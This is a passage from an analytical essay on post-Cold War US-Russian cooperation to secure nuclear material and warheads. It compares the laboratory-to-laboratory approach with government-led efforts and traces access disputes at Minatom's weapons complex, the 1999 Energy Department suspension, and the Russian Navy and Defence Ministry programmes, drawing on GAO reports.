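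These figures count the places where work had begun, which is a generous standard, but they still show that the scientists reached more of the most important places.

### How the scientists reduced suspicion

The two teams planned the first demonstration together and wrote the plan in Russian and English. Half of the equipment was Russian and half American. The government track had less freedom to buy Russian equipment because the 1991 law favoured American goods, while the laboratories could buy from anyone. Engineers at Obninsk, where both tracks operated, told Stern that they had changed suppliers in the middle of a lab-to-lab project after finding a better device, and that the government track did not allow this. Russian engineers could understand and repair Russian equipment more easily. Using it probably also gave security officers less reason to worry about what an American camera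 might contain.

The laboratory contracts also involved less intrusive checks than the government agreements, which gave American officials the right, on 30 days' notice, to audit the use of aid and visit the sites that received it. Each laboratory contract listed specific products, and the Americans paid for each one after examining it, so a Russian director knew when he signed what his guests would ask to see. For the most sensitive buildings, the two sides agreed in autumn 1995 to accept photographs and certificates instead of a visit.

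Each side was responsible for persuading its own officials. Hecker described the rule to Talmadge as "you work your government, we'll work our government". By the time a ministry received a plan, engineers in both countries had committed to it, and officials found it hard to refuse or add conditions.

A 1995 episode suggests how much this order of events mattered. The two governments decided to write a joint report to Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin on the security of nuclear material. The Pentagon and the State Department insisted on including a tentative laboratory plan for Russia's warhead assembly plants before the Russian scientists had won support for it in Moscow. Russian officials promptly rejected that part of the plan, and the laboratories needed about two years to recover from the setback.

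The Russian scientists brought FSB officers into the early talks, as they did with their ministry, because they thought no project would last without the service's agreement. An officer could then ask the engineers to move a camera or drop a room from a tour rather than veto the project. Talmadge's evidence for the early invitations is an e-mail Hecker wrote ten years later. Hecker knew the work at first hand, but he was also the leading advocate of the laboratory approach. The FSB became more obstructive after 1997, when it lost this early role, which gives his account some support.

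*The Human Dimension* (Kassianova and Hecker, 2023) calls personal relationships and trust integral to the cooperation, and most participants say the same. Yet several of these methods would also help people who distrust each other, such as payment on delivery, which protects a buyer from a dishonest supplier, and a fixed list of products, which protects a host from a guest seeking other information. Personal trust probably mattered most at the start, when Belugin had to sign before he had seen how the Americans would behave.

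### The American case for central control

Some Energy Department officials thought the approach that the scientists called flexible was disorganized. They told Talmadge that the laboratories had chosen sites almost at random, without ranking which sites or buildings to secure first. Results varied with the team members' expertise and preferences. Scientists sometimes chose projects to build trust, even when others would have produced a working security system sooner, and some projects were only indirectly related to security. Officials also complained that laboratories promoted their own products.

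The last complaint is plausible, since weapons scientists had fewer opportunities after the Cold War and welcomed the Russian work. The programme had also outgrown its early methods. Annual spending on both tracks rose from a few million dollars to almost 115 million in fiscal year 1997, and the department was legally responsible for it. "You can't just rely on individuals once a program becomes this large," said Leonard Spector, a former senior official. He and his colleagues feared that one damning audit could end the effort.

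The National Academies committee partly agreed in 1999. It found that the programme had mostly pursued "targets of opportunity" and had not systematically addressed the worst weaknesses in Russia. Russia's atomic energy minister told the committee that he wanted an integrated system and worried that the projects did not fit together. Headquarters had been in control for about two years by then, so the laboratories were not solely to blame. The committee also criticised headquarters staff for micromanaging technical work and wanted site managers from the laboratories to run each project.

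From mid-1994 a joint committee of American and Russian laboratory staff set the laboratories' priorities, and it later produced a common plan for Minatom's weapons sites. The disagreement was about projects like the Arzamas-16 demonstration, which protected nothing directly. A manager who ranked projects by the amount of uranium they secured would have rejected it, but Minatom's weapons plants became more interested in taking part after seeing it. Ranking sites by risk was useful only once the Russians were willing to open them. The government negotiators had started with the right priority, highly enriched uranium, but for two years they could not enter any building that contained it.

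Defense Department officials objected to comparing the two tracks. They told GAO that the tracks complemented each other, and GAO revised its report to say so. Their objection was fair, because the government track did some things that the laboratories were less suited to do. At Obninsk it set up a centre to train Russian specialists in protecting nuclear material, which Stern considered arguably the most important part of the programme.

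### How much the weak Russian state helped

Talmadge attributes part of the scientists' freedom to the weakness of the Russian government. In 1992 and 1993 Mikhailov could approve foreign projects largely on his own, while other ministries were still arguing over their responsibilities. A stronger state would have had more offices to consult and would hardly have approved work at a weapons institute in a weekend. The institutes' poverty also helped. The National Academies committee heard that some Russian institutes would agree to any approach American specialists recommended if American money came with it.

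But the same weakness held up the American diplomats, who could not find out which Russian agency had the authority to make an agreement. It cannot explain why Minatom, under the same minister, refused them in March 1994 and accepted the American scientists in June. Their requests differed somewhat, since the diplomats wanted to start with fuel factories and the scientists with a demonstration and a research reactor. Even so, the scientists were soon working at sites far more secret than a fuel factory.

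Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus also had new, poor governments, but they were more willing than Russia to let Americans into sites with weapons-usable material, and they granted access through ordinary government agreements. They had far fewer nuclear sites and no weapons design institutes to hide. Formal diplomacy seems to have failed in Russia mainly because of what the Russians wanted to keep secret.

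The FSB began tightening its control over the sites in late 1995, but the laboratories still started work at three new ones in 1996, including Krasnoyarsk-26. The controls became strict only in 1998. By then Washington had abolished the separate laboratory track, so it is unknown how that track would have fared under a stronger FSB. The closest comparison is the Russian Navy's programme, where the Kurchatov Institute acted as go-between and the original scientists stayed in charge. That programme kept expanding after 1998, although the navy also had more political independence than Minatom's plants.

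## The warhead assembly plants: photographs in place of visits, and the American halt of 1999

When Washington abolished the laboratories' separate track in 1997, work had not begun at the four plants that assembled and dismantled Russia's nuclear warheads. The scientists had devised a way to secure the plants without sending Americans inside. The Energy Department accepted this method in writing that winter, but less than two years later it refused to sign any contracts for the plants.

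### What the plants held

The four plants were in closed cities that Russia later renamed. Avangard was in Arzamas-16 (Sarov), Elektrokhimpribor in Sverdlovsk-45 (Lesnoy), the Instrument Making Plant in Zlatoust-36 (Trekhgornyy) and START in Penza-19 (Zarechnyy). According to Talmadge, each held thousands or tens of thousands of kilograms of both plutonium and highly enriched uranium. At eight kilograms per bomb, 10,000 kilograms of plutonium would be enough for 1,250 bombs. Dismantling a warhead also leaves components that one or two people can carry.

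The same work made the plants very hard to open, because a visitor to an assembly hall might see parts of Russia's current warheads. Russian law classified the design, operation, construction and security arrangements of every facility in the weapons complex, so even an alarm's position was a state secret. Minatom gave the Americans only rough estimates of how many buildings at the plants contained nuclear material. As late as 2000, GAO found that the Energy Department did not know how many of the buildings needed new security systems or what kind of material those systems would protect.

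### How assurances were meant to work

The scientists' method was to accept evidence, which they called assurances, in place of a visit. Russian staff would install the equipment, and Russian officials would then certify the work in writing. The relevant institutes would write technical reports on it, and the site would supply photographs and videotape of the equipment in use. The two sides could agree on further measures for a particular building.

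Replacing visits with photographs suited the Russian security service because its officers could examine each photograph before it left the site. But it meant that all the Americans' evidence came from the people they were paying. A director could photograph the site's only good door, or set up a security camera for the picture and remove it afterwards.

American engineers could check some of this evidence against what they already knew. The Energy Department's inspector general, whom Talmadge quotes, listed several ways to judge security work in a building Americans could not enter. They could study diagrams, talk to the site's staff, and draw inferences from what the site did and from how similar American plants worked. Operating data from the new equipment would be harder to fake than a photograph, since a motion detector that records nothing for a month is probably switched off.

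American and Russian laboratories agreed on the principle in autumn 1995 and tried it at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, the two institutes that designed Russia's warheads. The two teams' leaders had to work hard to gain each other's confidence, but they agreed on the evidence needed for each building, and work began in some of the most sensitive ones.

The scientists hoped to extend the method to the assembly plants, but a draft report to the two presidents disclosed the plan prematurely in 1995, which set them back about two years. The report was meant to review the whole cooperation, so officials in both countries fought over how to measure progress and whom to blame for failures, and never finished it.

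In the winter of 1997–98 the Energy Department and Minatom finally agreed in writing to use assurances at the plants. The department had asked Congress for extra money for them in its budget request for fiscal year 1998.

### New rules in Washington

In 1998 the Energy Department replaced the laboratories' case-by-case choices with a single set of guidelines for every site in Russia. That year it also formed the Technical Survey Team, a group of specialists from the American laboratories, to check all projects against the guidelines. Nobody in Russia had a say in the new rules. The department applied them to projects already under way and froze or cancelled some of these. Designs that Russian security officers had approved could lose Washington's approval.

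The guidelines favoured barriers close to the nuclear material, which also made access more important, since it is difficult to design a barrier for a room one has never seen. The survey team rejected assurances altogether, according to Talmadge, and federal managers tended to criticise projects that had gained little access.

The team generally did not visit Russian sites. It studied documents and interviewed the American project teams, so when it judged work in a closed building, it relied on people who had not been inside either. GAO reported that the team reviewed 30 sites between January 1999 and September 2000 and found that the new systems were reducing the risk of theft at 22 of them. At six others the systems had achieved little or nothing so far, and at the last two it was too early to tell. Lack of access was the reason at two of the six, Sarov and the Elektrostal fuel factory.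 At two more, the project teams had put the equipment at the perimeter instead of near the material.

In September 1999 the Energy Department suspended new contracts at the two design institutes and the four assembly plants, but let existing contracts at the institutes continue. Talmadge links the decision to the inspector general's audit, which found that lack of access made it harder to be sure that upgrades were "justified, properly installed, used, and maintained". She argues that officials seized on this finding and ignored the audit's list of other ways to judge the work. She places the department's ultimatum a few months after the audit, but the published audit dates from the same month as the suspension. Officials may have seen a draft earlier, or they may have used the audit to support a decision they had already made.

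In October 1999 the two governments signed a further agreement, which their negotiators had worked out over the summer. It made assurances acceptable wherever Russian law barred Americans from entering. The department did not act on it, and the suspension stayed in force. This was the second time in less than two years that the United States had agreed to accept assurances and then failed to follow through.

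### The case for the halt

The Energy Department had good reason to doubt what it was buying at the closed sites. At Sarov, formerly Arzamas-16, the American team gave equipment to Russian staff to install in buildings it could not enter. Security there improved a little, but the survey team judged that the risk of theft remained high. GAO found in 2000 that the American team there could not say which buildings had received systems the department had paid for. At Snezhinsk, formerly Chelyabinsk-70, the department spent about a million dollars on full upgrades for one building that no American had entered. An official later told GAO that the stricter policy would have ruled out that project.

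Work supervised from a distance was also slow. At one site in the weapons complex, the Russian workers had not been paid. At another, workers installed the systems only in their spare time, and a Russian contractor took 22 months to produce an incomplete design for one building.

A case that came to light later supports regular visits better than any evidence the department had in 1999. The Americans finished their upgrades at one Russian facility in 1998, and Russia kept them out from 1999 to 2002. According to GAO, they returned to find the equipment in severe disrepair and spent about $800,000 repairing it. Photographs from 1998 would have shown a working system. Only regular evidence, from visits or operating data, could have revealed the decay.

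These cases show that the department could not prove its money was well spent. They are weaker evidence that stopping work would make the uranium safer. Sarov's high risk of theft was also a reason to do more there, and poorly supervised security improvements are usually better than none. The halt made more sense as a way to pressure Russia, in the hope that Minatom would open its buildings to keep American money coming.

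### Talmadge's case against it

Talmadge thinks this pressure could not have worked, because Russian secrecy law made the American demand impossible to meet. She also thinks 1999 was the worst possible time to make it, because Vladimir Putin and the security services were gaining power. Russian scientists had helped to negotiate the 1997 agreement, and when Washington dropped it, those who still argued for cooperation lost credibility and morale. Many of the scientists were already complaining that managers with little technical knowledge were giving them orders.

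Her most serious charge is that the halt seemed to confirm the security services' suspicion of spying. An officer could easily have reasoned that if the Americans mainly wanted to protect plutonium, they would accept photographs and keep paying for locks. Instead they were willing to leave the plutonium poorly guarded unless they could go inside, as one would expect of spies. But an honest official who had to account to Congress for every dollar would also have insisted on going inside.

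The evidence for this effect on the security services is thin. Talmadge takes it from a study that Bukharin, Bunn and Luongo published in 2000, and she names no Russian officer who drew that conclusion. The services had also tightened their controls in 1998, before the suspension, so the halt cannot have started their suspicions. It probably weakened the Russians who had been arguing against them.

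One case counts against her view that pressure was useless. In 1999 the Energy Department also suspended work at a civilian site that would not give it access. Talks resumed in 2001, the Russians let the Americans in, and the department expected to start work early in 2003. GAO does not name the site in this passage, but the description fits Elektrostal, where the department had stopped work because it could not get into the buildings that held highly enriched uranium. Withholding money may therefore have worked where Russia had less to hide, though similar pressure over the same years achieved almost nothing at the design institutes and assembly plants.

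### Assurances return, and a disappointing agreement

The Energy Department softened its position within four months. Where Russia refused a visit, its January 2000 guidance once again let project teams propose assurances for the department's approval. Besides the usual certificates, these could include an inspection by a single member of the American team, and photographs and video of the area before and after installation. The agreed evidence became part of the contract, and the department paid only after receiving it.

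Pictures taken before the work began would be most useful to the Americans, who could use them to design the system. These pictures were also likely to worry Russian security officers most, because they would show the weaknesses the Americans were paying to correct. The department chose Sarov and Snezhinsk for pilot projects, but 13 months later it had not reached an agreement with either.

By early 2003 the Americans had had one modest success, at Snezhinsk, where they used video and photographs to assess the weak points of part of a building. Officials had usually insisted on a visit for this step, so the result suggests that pictures could help with design as well as with later checks. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the team could walk through the rest of the building, and the department had not yet used the method anywhere else.

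The two governments were also negotiating a general access agreement, which they signed in September 2001. The Energy Department expected the agreement to open several buildings it could not enter. In practice the agreement covered which American officials could visit, how often and for how long. Officials in both countries told GAO that it had done little to open new buildings and had in some cases reduced access. A list of approved visitors also gave Minatom grounds for turning away anyone not on it. In July 2002 Minatom used the list to keep out GAO auditors who wanted to see Mayak and the fuel factory at Novosibirsk. The Energy Department had enough access to Novosibirsk, a civilian site, to build a new storage facility there.

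The department lowered its claims for the agreement as the results came in. In February 2001, before the signing, it said the agreement would give its officials greater access to sensitive sites. In April 2002 it called the agreement comprehensive and said it would open new buildings. By March 2003 it said the agreement had only ever been meant to preserve existing access.

### Counting the closed buildings

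In February 2001 the Americans could not enter 93 of the 127 buildings in the weapons complex that needed better security, or 73 per cent. In January 2003 they could not enter 98 of 133, or 74 per cent. The number they could enter had risen from 34 to 35, and the 35 included buildings that the department only expected to enter. Three and a half years after the suspension, the department had still done no work at the assembly plants, although it had planned to start preliminary work there in fiscal year 2001.

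The figures for completed work come from four GAO reports, and the Energy Department's list of buildings changed each time.

| Weapons-complex buildings | Early 2000 | Early 2001 | Early 2003 | Late 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the department's list | 171 | 127 | 133 | 124 |
| Upgrades complete | 11 | 9 | 14 | 41 |
| Closed to Americans | no figure | 93 | 98 | no figure |

The number of completed buildings appears to fall from 11 to 9 in 2000 because the earlier list included supporting buildings that contained no nuclear material. The 2003 list included alarm stations, and the 2006 list covered only buildings where the department planned to work. Despite these differences, it is still clear that there was hardly any progress between 2000 and 2003 and a good deal more afterwards.

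Work was much further along at other kinds of site. By January 2003 the department had finished 85 of 110 buildings at civilian and naval fuel sites, compared with 14 of 133 in the weapons complex. In all, it had protected about 228 tonnes of weapons-usable material, 38 per cent of an estimated 600 tonnes. Two years earlier the figure had been 32 per cent, including material in buildings that had received only the quick first-stage upgrades.

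The share of material protected rose faster than the number of protected buildings because some buildings held several tonnes each. At Mayak, where Americans had some access, the protected amount rose from 15 to 28 tonnes in two years. The department would have protected much of the remaining material first if it could have reached it.

### Money for work outside the buildings

The programme had enough money. It carried about 86 million dollars of unspent funds into fiscal year 2000, partly because limits on access had delayed its projects. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave it another 150 million, which brought its funds for fiscal year 2002 to about three times the previous year's. The department then promised to finish in 2008 instead of 2010, though it still could not enter most of the buildings it had to secure.

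The new money went mainly to purposes other than securing buildings. Building security took an average of 72 per cent of the programme's spending between 1993 and 2000, but 43 per cent in 2001 and 2002. The rest went to secure trucks and railcars, equipment for guards, new regulations, the maintenance of older systems, and the conversion of highly enriched uranium into a form that could not be used in weapons.

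Much of this work avoided the access problem. American officials could inspect a railcar outside a closed city, so Minatom gave them enough access for transport projects to move quickly. Most of the new aid for guards went to the weapons complex. The United States bought helmets, bulletproof vests and winter uniforms for Russian guards there, although its officials could not enter many of the buildings those guards protected.

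GAO accepted that these projects were useful but doubted that they brought the department closer to its goal of securing every building. The department objected because it considered nuclear material most vulnerable in transit. But vests and helmets protect mainly against outside attackers. The department's own nuclear security agency considered insider theft the greatest threat, and that was harder to address without working in the rooms where people handled the material.

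The department also cited the number of contracts it had signed with Minatom as evidence that work in the weapons complex was speeding up. GAO examined the contracts and found that in 2002 the department had signed 39 for work at several buildings in the complex. Twenty of them were worth less than $20,000 each, although upgrading one building could cost more than $1 million. Several contracts paid Russian sites to write procedures for letting American officials visit.

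### New storage buildings

The Energy Department also proposed that a site move its uranium and plutonium into one storage building. The department would pay to construct or convert that building instead of upgrading many old ones.

A new storage building appealed to both sides because it contained no nuclear secrets while it was empty. Americans could help design it, watch workers install the alarms, and test the alarms before the first container arrived, without needing to see the old workshops. The Russians would have fewer places to guard, and visitors would learn less about what went on elsewhere. At the Novosibirsk fuel factory, a single new storage building had replaced nine dilapidated ones, although the Americans already had adequate access there.

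A central store would solve only part of the problem at a warhead plant. Workers must take material out of the store to assemble or dismantle warheads, and somebody could steal it from the workshop or in transit. Once the store was full, the Americans would again need visits or assurances to know whether the site was using the alarms.

Even the design work was slow. From 1999 the department signed three design contracts for a store at Chelyabinsk-70, and the third replaced the first two, which were outdated or incomplete. By March 2003 it had not signed one for Arzamas-16. The department described these plans as significant progress, but GAO called the progress at Chelyabinsk-70 minimal.

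### The plants after 2003

Work in the weapons complex sped up after 2003. A joint working group of the Energy Department and Rosatom, which replaced Minatom in 2004, developed other ways to check the work, including remote video monitoring. This allowed progress in sensitive buildings that American teams had been unable to reach. In June 2005 the two sides signed a plan covering 20 civilian and weapons sites, with work to finish by the end of 2008. American officials told GAO that Russia had let them into almost all the sites and buildings in the plan.

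By late 2006 the department reported 92 of 124 weapons-complex buildings as secure. GAO objected that 51 of them had received only the quick upgrades, which do little against theft by employees. The other 41 were complete, still about three times the number in 2003. These results partly support Talmadge's argument, because some of the progress came from the kind of substitute for a visit that the department had rejected in 1999. They also weaken her claim that Russian law made access impossible, since Russian officials opened many buildings whose contents they described as state secrets.

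The 2005 plan left out two of the four plants that assembled and dismantled warheads. The Energy Department believed these two held hundreds of tonnes of weapons-usable material in many buildings. The fact that only two were left out does not prove that Americans had entered the others, because a plant that had stopped handling warheads would also not have been counted among the omissions.

American officials had tried to win access by offering it first. In November 2004 they took senior Russian officials to some of the most sensitive American weapons sites, including Pantex in Texas, the only US plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. In the 1990s Russia had refused to open parts of Mayak because their American equivalents were closed to Russians. The Pantex visit removed that objection for the assembly plants, but Rosatom still refused to let Americans into the Russian ones.

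The department then offered to help without going inside, but Rosatom turned that down too, saying it was not interested in cooperating at the two plants. American officials had very little hope that it would change its mind. GAO attributed the refusal to the sensitive nature of the work there. But without visits, the Americans would have seen little beyond what Rosatom chose to send them, so fear of what visitors might see was probably not the only reason. Accepting new locks would also have meant admitting that the existing ones were inadequate.

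## Warheads and naval fuel: an open navy and a closed Defence Ministry

While Minatom kept Americans out of its warhead plants, the Russian Navy let them pay for fences around piers where it loaded nuclear weapons onto submarines. In the same years the Defence Ministry's 12th Main Directorate, which guards and maintains Russia's warheads, asked the United States for 123 kilometres of fencing but would not say where the fencing would go. The navy and the directorate were part of the same armed forces and subject to the same secrecy law. Yet by early 2003 the Americans had improved security at 33 of the navy's 36 warhead sites, while the ministry had admitted the Pentagon to only two sites, for demonstrations.

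According to GAO, Russia kept warheads at three kinds of site. Permanent stores held them in bunkers, separately from the missiles and bombs that would carry them. At operational sites, crews attached warheads to missiles or loaded them onto submarines. At rail transfer points, crews moved them between trains and lorries. The Energy Department worked with the navy at all three kinds of site. The Pentagon worked with the 12th Main Directorate and concentrated on the permanent stores.

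In one respect, warhead sites were easier to open to American visitors than assembly plants. Officials of both American departments said they did not need to enter the bunkers, because most of the new equipment went on the perimeter, at the gates and in the guards' buildings. Visitors would still learn a lot about the guards. The first round of work at a site cost about a million dollars and needed little study. The full set of improvements cost about ten million, and the Americans would not start on it without first visiting the site to assess its weak points.

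### The navy's go-between

In 1995 the navy asked the Kurchatov Institute to act as its intermediary with the United States. The institute designed the navy's reactors and trained its nuclear staff, and its scientists had just secured Building 116 with their American colleagues. Naval officers who had never met an American engineer could ask Russians they had worked with for years what the Americans were like.

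The scientists did not wait for the slow formal negotiations to finish. In February 1996 they signed a protocol that called for "one small, coherent and experienced U.S. team" to handle every project, and the American side chose four people from four laboratories. After a few exchange visits, work began in May at Site 49, the naval base at Severomorsk. The Energy Department, the institute and the navy did not issue a joint statement of support until July. An Energy Department official told Talmadge that the scientists had started "virtually without top-level permission".

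Site 49 had Russia's largest store of fresh naval fuel, meaning fuel that has not yet been in a reactor. The store held more than a tonne of fresh and spent fuel, and battlecruisers nearby carried a large but unknown amount more.

Much of what is publicly known about the methods comes from Morten Bremer Maerli, who interviewed many of the participants and published his accounts in the Yaderny Kontrol Digest (2002), a Russian arms control journal, and the Naval War College Review (2003). Talmadge quotes him as saying that experts from both countries assessed a site together before and after the work, and that the Americans did not demand strict inspections. Maerli thought the information the Russians volunteered was likely to make up for whatever the Americans lost by giving up formal inspections.

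Americans went inside the naval fuel sites, unlike the warhead plants, for which the laboratories had worked out assurances instead. In January 2001 they could enter every building that held naval fuel, but they could not enter 12 per cent of the buildings at civilian sites or 73 per cent of those in the weapons complex.

The navy also made all work conditional on keeping the same American team and the same Energy Department manager, and it resisted when the department tried to go back on this. Energy Department headquarters sometimes threatened to give the work to a different laboratory, but the staff of a powerful senator from the leading laboratory's state, whom Talmadge does not name, blocked each attempt. On the Russian side, Admiral Nikolai Yurasov, who headed the Defence Ministry's inspectorate for nuclear safety and security, dealt with opponents in the military and eased relations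 with the FSB. At Minatom's sites, by contrast, many American scientists left the programme, and each departure delayed negotiations by months or years.

### What "33 of 36" means

Once the fuel work was going well, the navy asked for help with its warheads. The Energy Department began that work in 1999 and had committed $159 million to it by early 2003. The work improved 33 sites, including 5 permanent stores, 4 rail transfer points and 24 operational sites.

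All 33 sites had received the quick first round of upgrades, which were repaired or new fences, better guard towers and barriers at the vehicle gates. Only eight had the full set, and work was under way at five more. So the navy was open, but most of its sites were still poorly protected against theft by insiders.

The Americans had also never visited nine of the 33 sites they had paid to improve, though they had been to others as many as four times. The Defence Ministry restricted access to some of the nine. For the rest, officials said they could reach only a limited number of sites each year and planned to visit them all eventually. The department's stated practice was to check the work at warhead sites before paying for it, and since 1999 it had refused to sign contracts at Russia's weapons design institutes because it could not enter the buildings. It seems to have been more patient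 with the navy, perhaps because its team had visited most of the navy's sites and had less reason to worry about the others.

In July 2002 Minatom turned GAO's auditors away, but on the same trip the navy showed them the fuel store at Site 49 and two warhead sites, where they inspected barriers, fences and guard towers that the Energy Department had supplied.

### Fences for places without names

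In 1995 the Pentagon and the Russian Defence Ministry signed an agreement on securing warhead sites. The Pentagon chose to help secure the permanent stores, partly because its only partner was the 12th Main Directorate, which ran the large national stores and shared control of the smaller ones on military bases. American officials also said this choice spared them some difficult decisions about helping military units that had weapons ready for use.

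The directorate considered the number and location of its stores too sensitive to share. It told the Americans only that it needed 123 kilometres of new perimeter fence for 52 locations. The Pentagon had to estimate the work needed across the country from these two figures. It bought the full length of fencing, with three layers and sensors to detect intruders, and began delivering it in late 1997. The ministry promised to install it at its own expense.

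By spring 2002 the Defence Ministry reported that it had installed 42 kilometres of fencing, about a third of the total. It was more than two years behind schedule on the rest and would not say how many sites had fences or which ones. A year later it had neither updated the figure nor given a new completion date.

The Pentagon estimated that installation cost about a million dollars a kilometre and said the ministry could not afford experienced contractors. But the Pentagon would not pay for the work unless its staff could see the sites. Digges (2002), reporting for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, attributed this to American procurement rules, which do not let the government pay for work it cannot inspect. Meanwhile, much of the equipment remained in its crates.

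Current and former American officials told Digges that they had discussed a way round the rule. Somebody would stand in front of a new fence holding that day's newspaper, and a Polaroid photograph would serve as proof of installation. The photograph would show that a fence existed on a certain date but not where it was, so with 52 unnamed locations the same stretch of fence could have appeared in many photographs. This was weaker than the assurances for the weapons complex, where the Americans at least knew which plant they were paying for.

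An anonymous source in the FSB told Digges that the American shipments could be packed with spy equipment, but gave no example. The idea was not absurd, because the ministry planned to surround nuclear warheads with a fence from a rival's defence department, and its built-in electronics could have hidden a transmitter. But Russian technicians could have taken the sensors apart before installing them, and the ministry had asked for the fence and put some of it up. Lack of money and the wish to hide the sites are enough to explain the delay.

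Even a completed fence would have left warheads vulnerable to insiders. In 1999 a senior member of the Defence Ministry said that the greatest threat to warheads came from people who knew the security systems and procedures from inside. Measures against insiders were part of the full set of improvements, which the Pentagon had not installed at any storage site.

### The test centre near Moscow

Because the Pentagon could not work at the storage sites, it tested its equipment at a Security Assessment and Training Center near Moscow, which it paid 25.9 million dollars to build. By early 2003 it had spent 35 million on testing and evaluating the full set of improvements. At the center, GAO's auditors saw the systems the Pentagon planned to install and some of the equipment the Defence Ministry used to screen people who worked with warheads.

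The centre suited a partner that was afraid of visitors. Russian officers could operate a sensor, examine its parts and decide whether they wanted it before anything American came near a bunker. The Americans learned how the equipment worked in Russian conditions without revealing any secrets. The centre could also train the directorate's guards.

But each store has its own terrain, roads and guardhouses, and a design that works at a test site may leave a blind spot at a real one, so the Pentagon wanted every store assessed. By early 2003 it had bought, tested and approved its equipment but had nowhere to install it.

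### The lost invitation and the 2003 agreement

According to Digges, Russia quietly invited Pentagon officials to inspect eight sensitive warhead sites, after the Americans had sought an invitation for years. The offer came to nothing early in 2002, when the Bush administration halted the programme. The law required the administration to certify that Russia was keeping its arms control commitments. It declined because it doubted Russia's account of its chemical and biological weapons and because Moscow would not share information about a bio-engineered strain of anthrax. New contracts stopped for eight months.

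Kenneth Luongo, of the Russian American Nuclear Security Advisory Council, a private body that advised both governments, was furious. "After six, seven, eight years, finally it's coming to fruition," he told Digges, and officials had stopped it to make "an ideological point". He feared that the offer might never come again. Jon Wolfsthal, a former Energy Department official, believed that the administration had asked for the weapons information partly because it knew the Russians would refuse, though this was a critic's guess. Whatever the motives, the American government, not the Russian one, held up work on warhead stores for most of 2002.

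Luongo's fear proved wrong. In spring 2002 Russia had adopted a law that allowed Americans into warhead sites, though agreeing on how to apply it took longer than the two sides expected. The Pentagon was confident enough to sign an $83 million contract in September for full improvements at eight storage sites, probably the same eight. In February 2003 it signed an access agreement with the Defence Ministry, and it expected work to start that spring.

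The agreement gave Pentagon representatives limited access to warhead sites, and only to those where the Defence Ministry had requested help. Minatom's agreement of September 2001 had also settled the details of visits, but few new buildings opened after it. The Defence Ministry's agreement came with a list of stores and a signed contract for them, which is probably why work followed.

### The worry about strengthening Russia's forces

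Some Americans doubted that their government should be guarding Russian warheads at all. Digges reported that many hardliners in the Pentagon objected that American money for dismantling weapons let the Kremlin spend its own on new ones. Others worried that a stronger fence at a submarine pier might help Russia operate its nuclear force, since the warheads there were part of a working force, while those in permanent storage were out of use and some were waiting for dismantlement.

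Energy Department officials disagreed, believing that better security at naval sites would not increase Russia's military capability. GAO declined to take a position. Fences do not improve a missile's range or accuracy, but foreign money for protecting piers lets a navy spend more elsewhere, and security that stops thieves also helps protect a base from sabotage. The gain to Russia's forces was probably small compared with the harm to everyone if a warhead disappeared.

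For the first three years of the naval warhead work, the American government had no common policy on which Russian sites to help secure. The Energy Department helped wherever the Russian navy asked, mostly at operational sites. In January 2003 new guidelines for the Energy and Defence Departments allowed help at stores and rail transfer points that supported the storage, consolidation or dismantlement of warheads or cuts in forces. With some exceptions, they barred help at sites where crews handled warheads for training or deployment, whether or not the warheads were attached to missiles.

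The rules affected the navy almost exclusively, because 27 of its 36 sites were operational. The Energy Department dropped its plans for full improvements at many of them. GAO reported in 2007 that the department planned no further help at 21 sites that had received only the quick first round. These sites were left with better fences but little new protection against their own staff, although the navy had been willing to let the Americans continue.

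The rules did permit work at rail transfer points, where Pentagon officials thought warheads were most vulnerable. But the 12th Main Directorate had told the Pentagon so little about these points that the Pentagon had no plan for them.

### The Bratislava summit and the 2008 deadline

Presidents Bush and Putin met in Bratislava in February 2005 and issued a joint statement on nuclear security. Afterwards Russia offered access to 15 more warhead sites. The Energy Department took seven and the Pentagon eight. In July 2006 the two presidents committed to finishing the improvements at nuclear material and warhead sites by the end of 2008.

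By the end of September 2006 the Americans had finished 62 of the 97 warhead sites they planned to improve. The Energy Department had completed 50 and the Pentagon 12. Forty-five of the finished sites were temporary ones, such as rail transfer points and navy piers, and 17 were permanent stores. Of the 35 sites still to be finished by the 2008 deadline, 24 were permanent stores, which had been the hardest to enter. The separate work on naval fuel was complete, with all 21 buildings secured for about $94 million.

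The Pentagon had spent about 420 million dollars on security at a quarter as many sites as the Energy Department, which had spent 374 million. This comparison makes the Energy Department look more efficient than it was, because a pier is smaller than a storage site with bunkers and the Pentagon's total included items such as a computerised warhead inventory and guard training. But part of the difference reflects the years when the Pentagon was buying and testing equipment it could not install.

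By now most of the obstacles were practical. The Defence Ministry had cleared only a few Russian contractors to work at warhead sites, so the Pentagon struggled to replace any that performed badly. Bad weather delayed work at four sites by about a month. The two American departments had once bought different alarm systems from different suppliers. They later agreed on common designs, which let them refuse the ministry's requests for extras.

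The ministry had still not agreed to let Americans return to 44 permanent stores to check that the equipment was in good order. Without visits or some substitute, the departments could not tell whether the Russians were maintaining it and might not be able to spend the money they had set aside for upkeep. Instead, they paid for regional centres that trained Russian staff and repaired equipment away from the stores. One opened near Murmansk in 2005 to serve all the Defence Ministry's fuel and warhead sites in the region. This arrangement meant the ministry did not have to show anyone a store, but the Americans had to rely on its word about conditions there.

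### Why the navy opened first

Talmadge argues that such cooperation goes best when officials set the goals, find the money and protect the programme politically, while scientists negotiate and carry out the individual projects. In her view, the work at Minatom's sites stalled because Washington upset this balance after 1997, while the navy programme mostly kept it. The navy programme is her best evidence because it ran in the same country, in the same years and for the same American department as the Minatom one.

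She uses it to reject a simpler account, in which governments do the easy jobs first and slow down when only the hard ones are left. The navy's team began at one of its most important bases and later moved from fuel to warheads, the opposite of what that account predicts.

Her argument is stronger on the order in which the work was done than on how difficult it was, because a site can hold a lot of uranium and few secrets. A visitor may learn something about a reactor from submarine fuel, but nothing about the design of a warhead. She compares the naval fuel sites, which were all open, with the weapons complex, which was mostly closed. The two groups differed both in who managed the work and in what the buildings contained, so the figures cannot show which difference mattered.

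The warhead sites make a better test, because the Americans wanted to see the same things at all of them: fences, gates and guardhouses. Pentagon officials suggested that Russian law might treat permanent stores as more sensitive than operational sites, which would help to explain why the navy could allow more access. But five of the navy's sites were permanent stores that it shared with the 12th Main Directorate. The navy asked the Energy Department to secure them, and the directorate asked the Pentagon to do the same. By January 2003 the Energy Department had finished the quick security upgrades at all five and the full set, which required a visit, at one. The Pentagon had not installed the full set at any store in Russia. Five sites are a small sample, and GAO does not say whether Americans had visited the other four. Even so, American engineers had visited at least one store that the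 directorate partly controlled while the directorate was turning the Pentagon away, so the secrecy of the stores cannot fully explain the difference in access.

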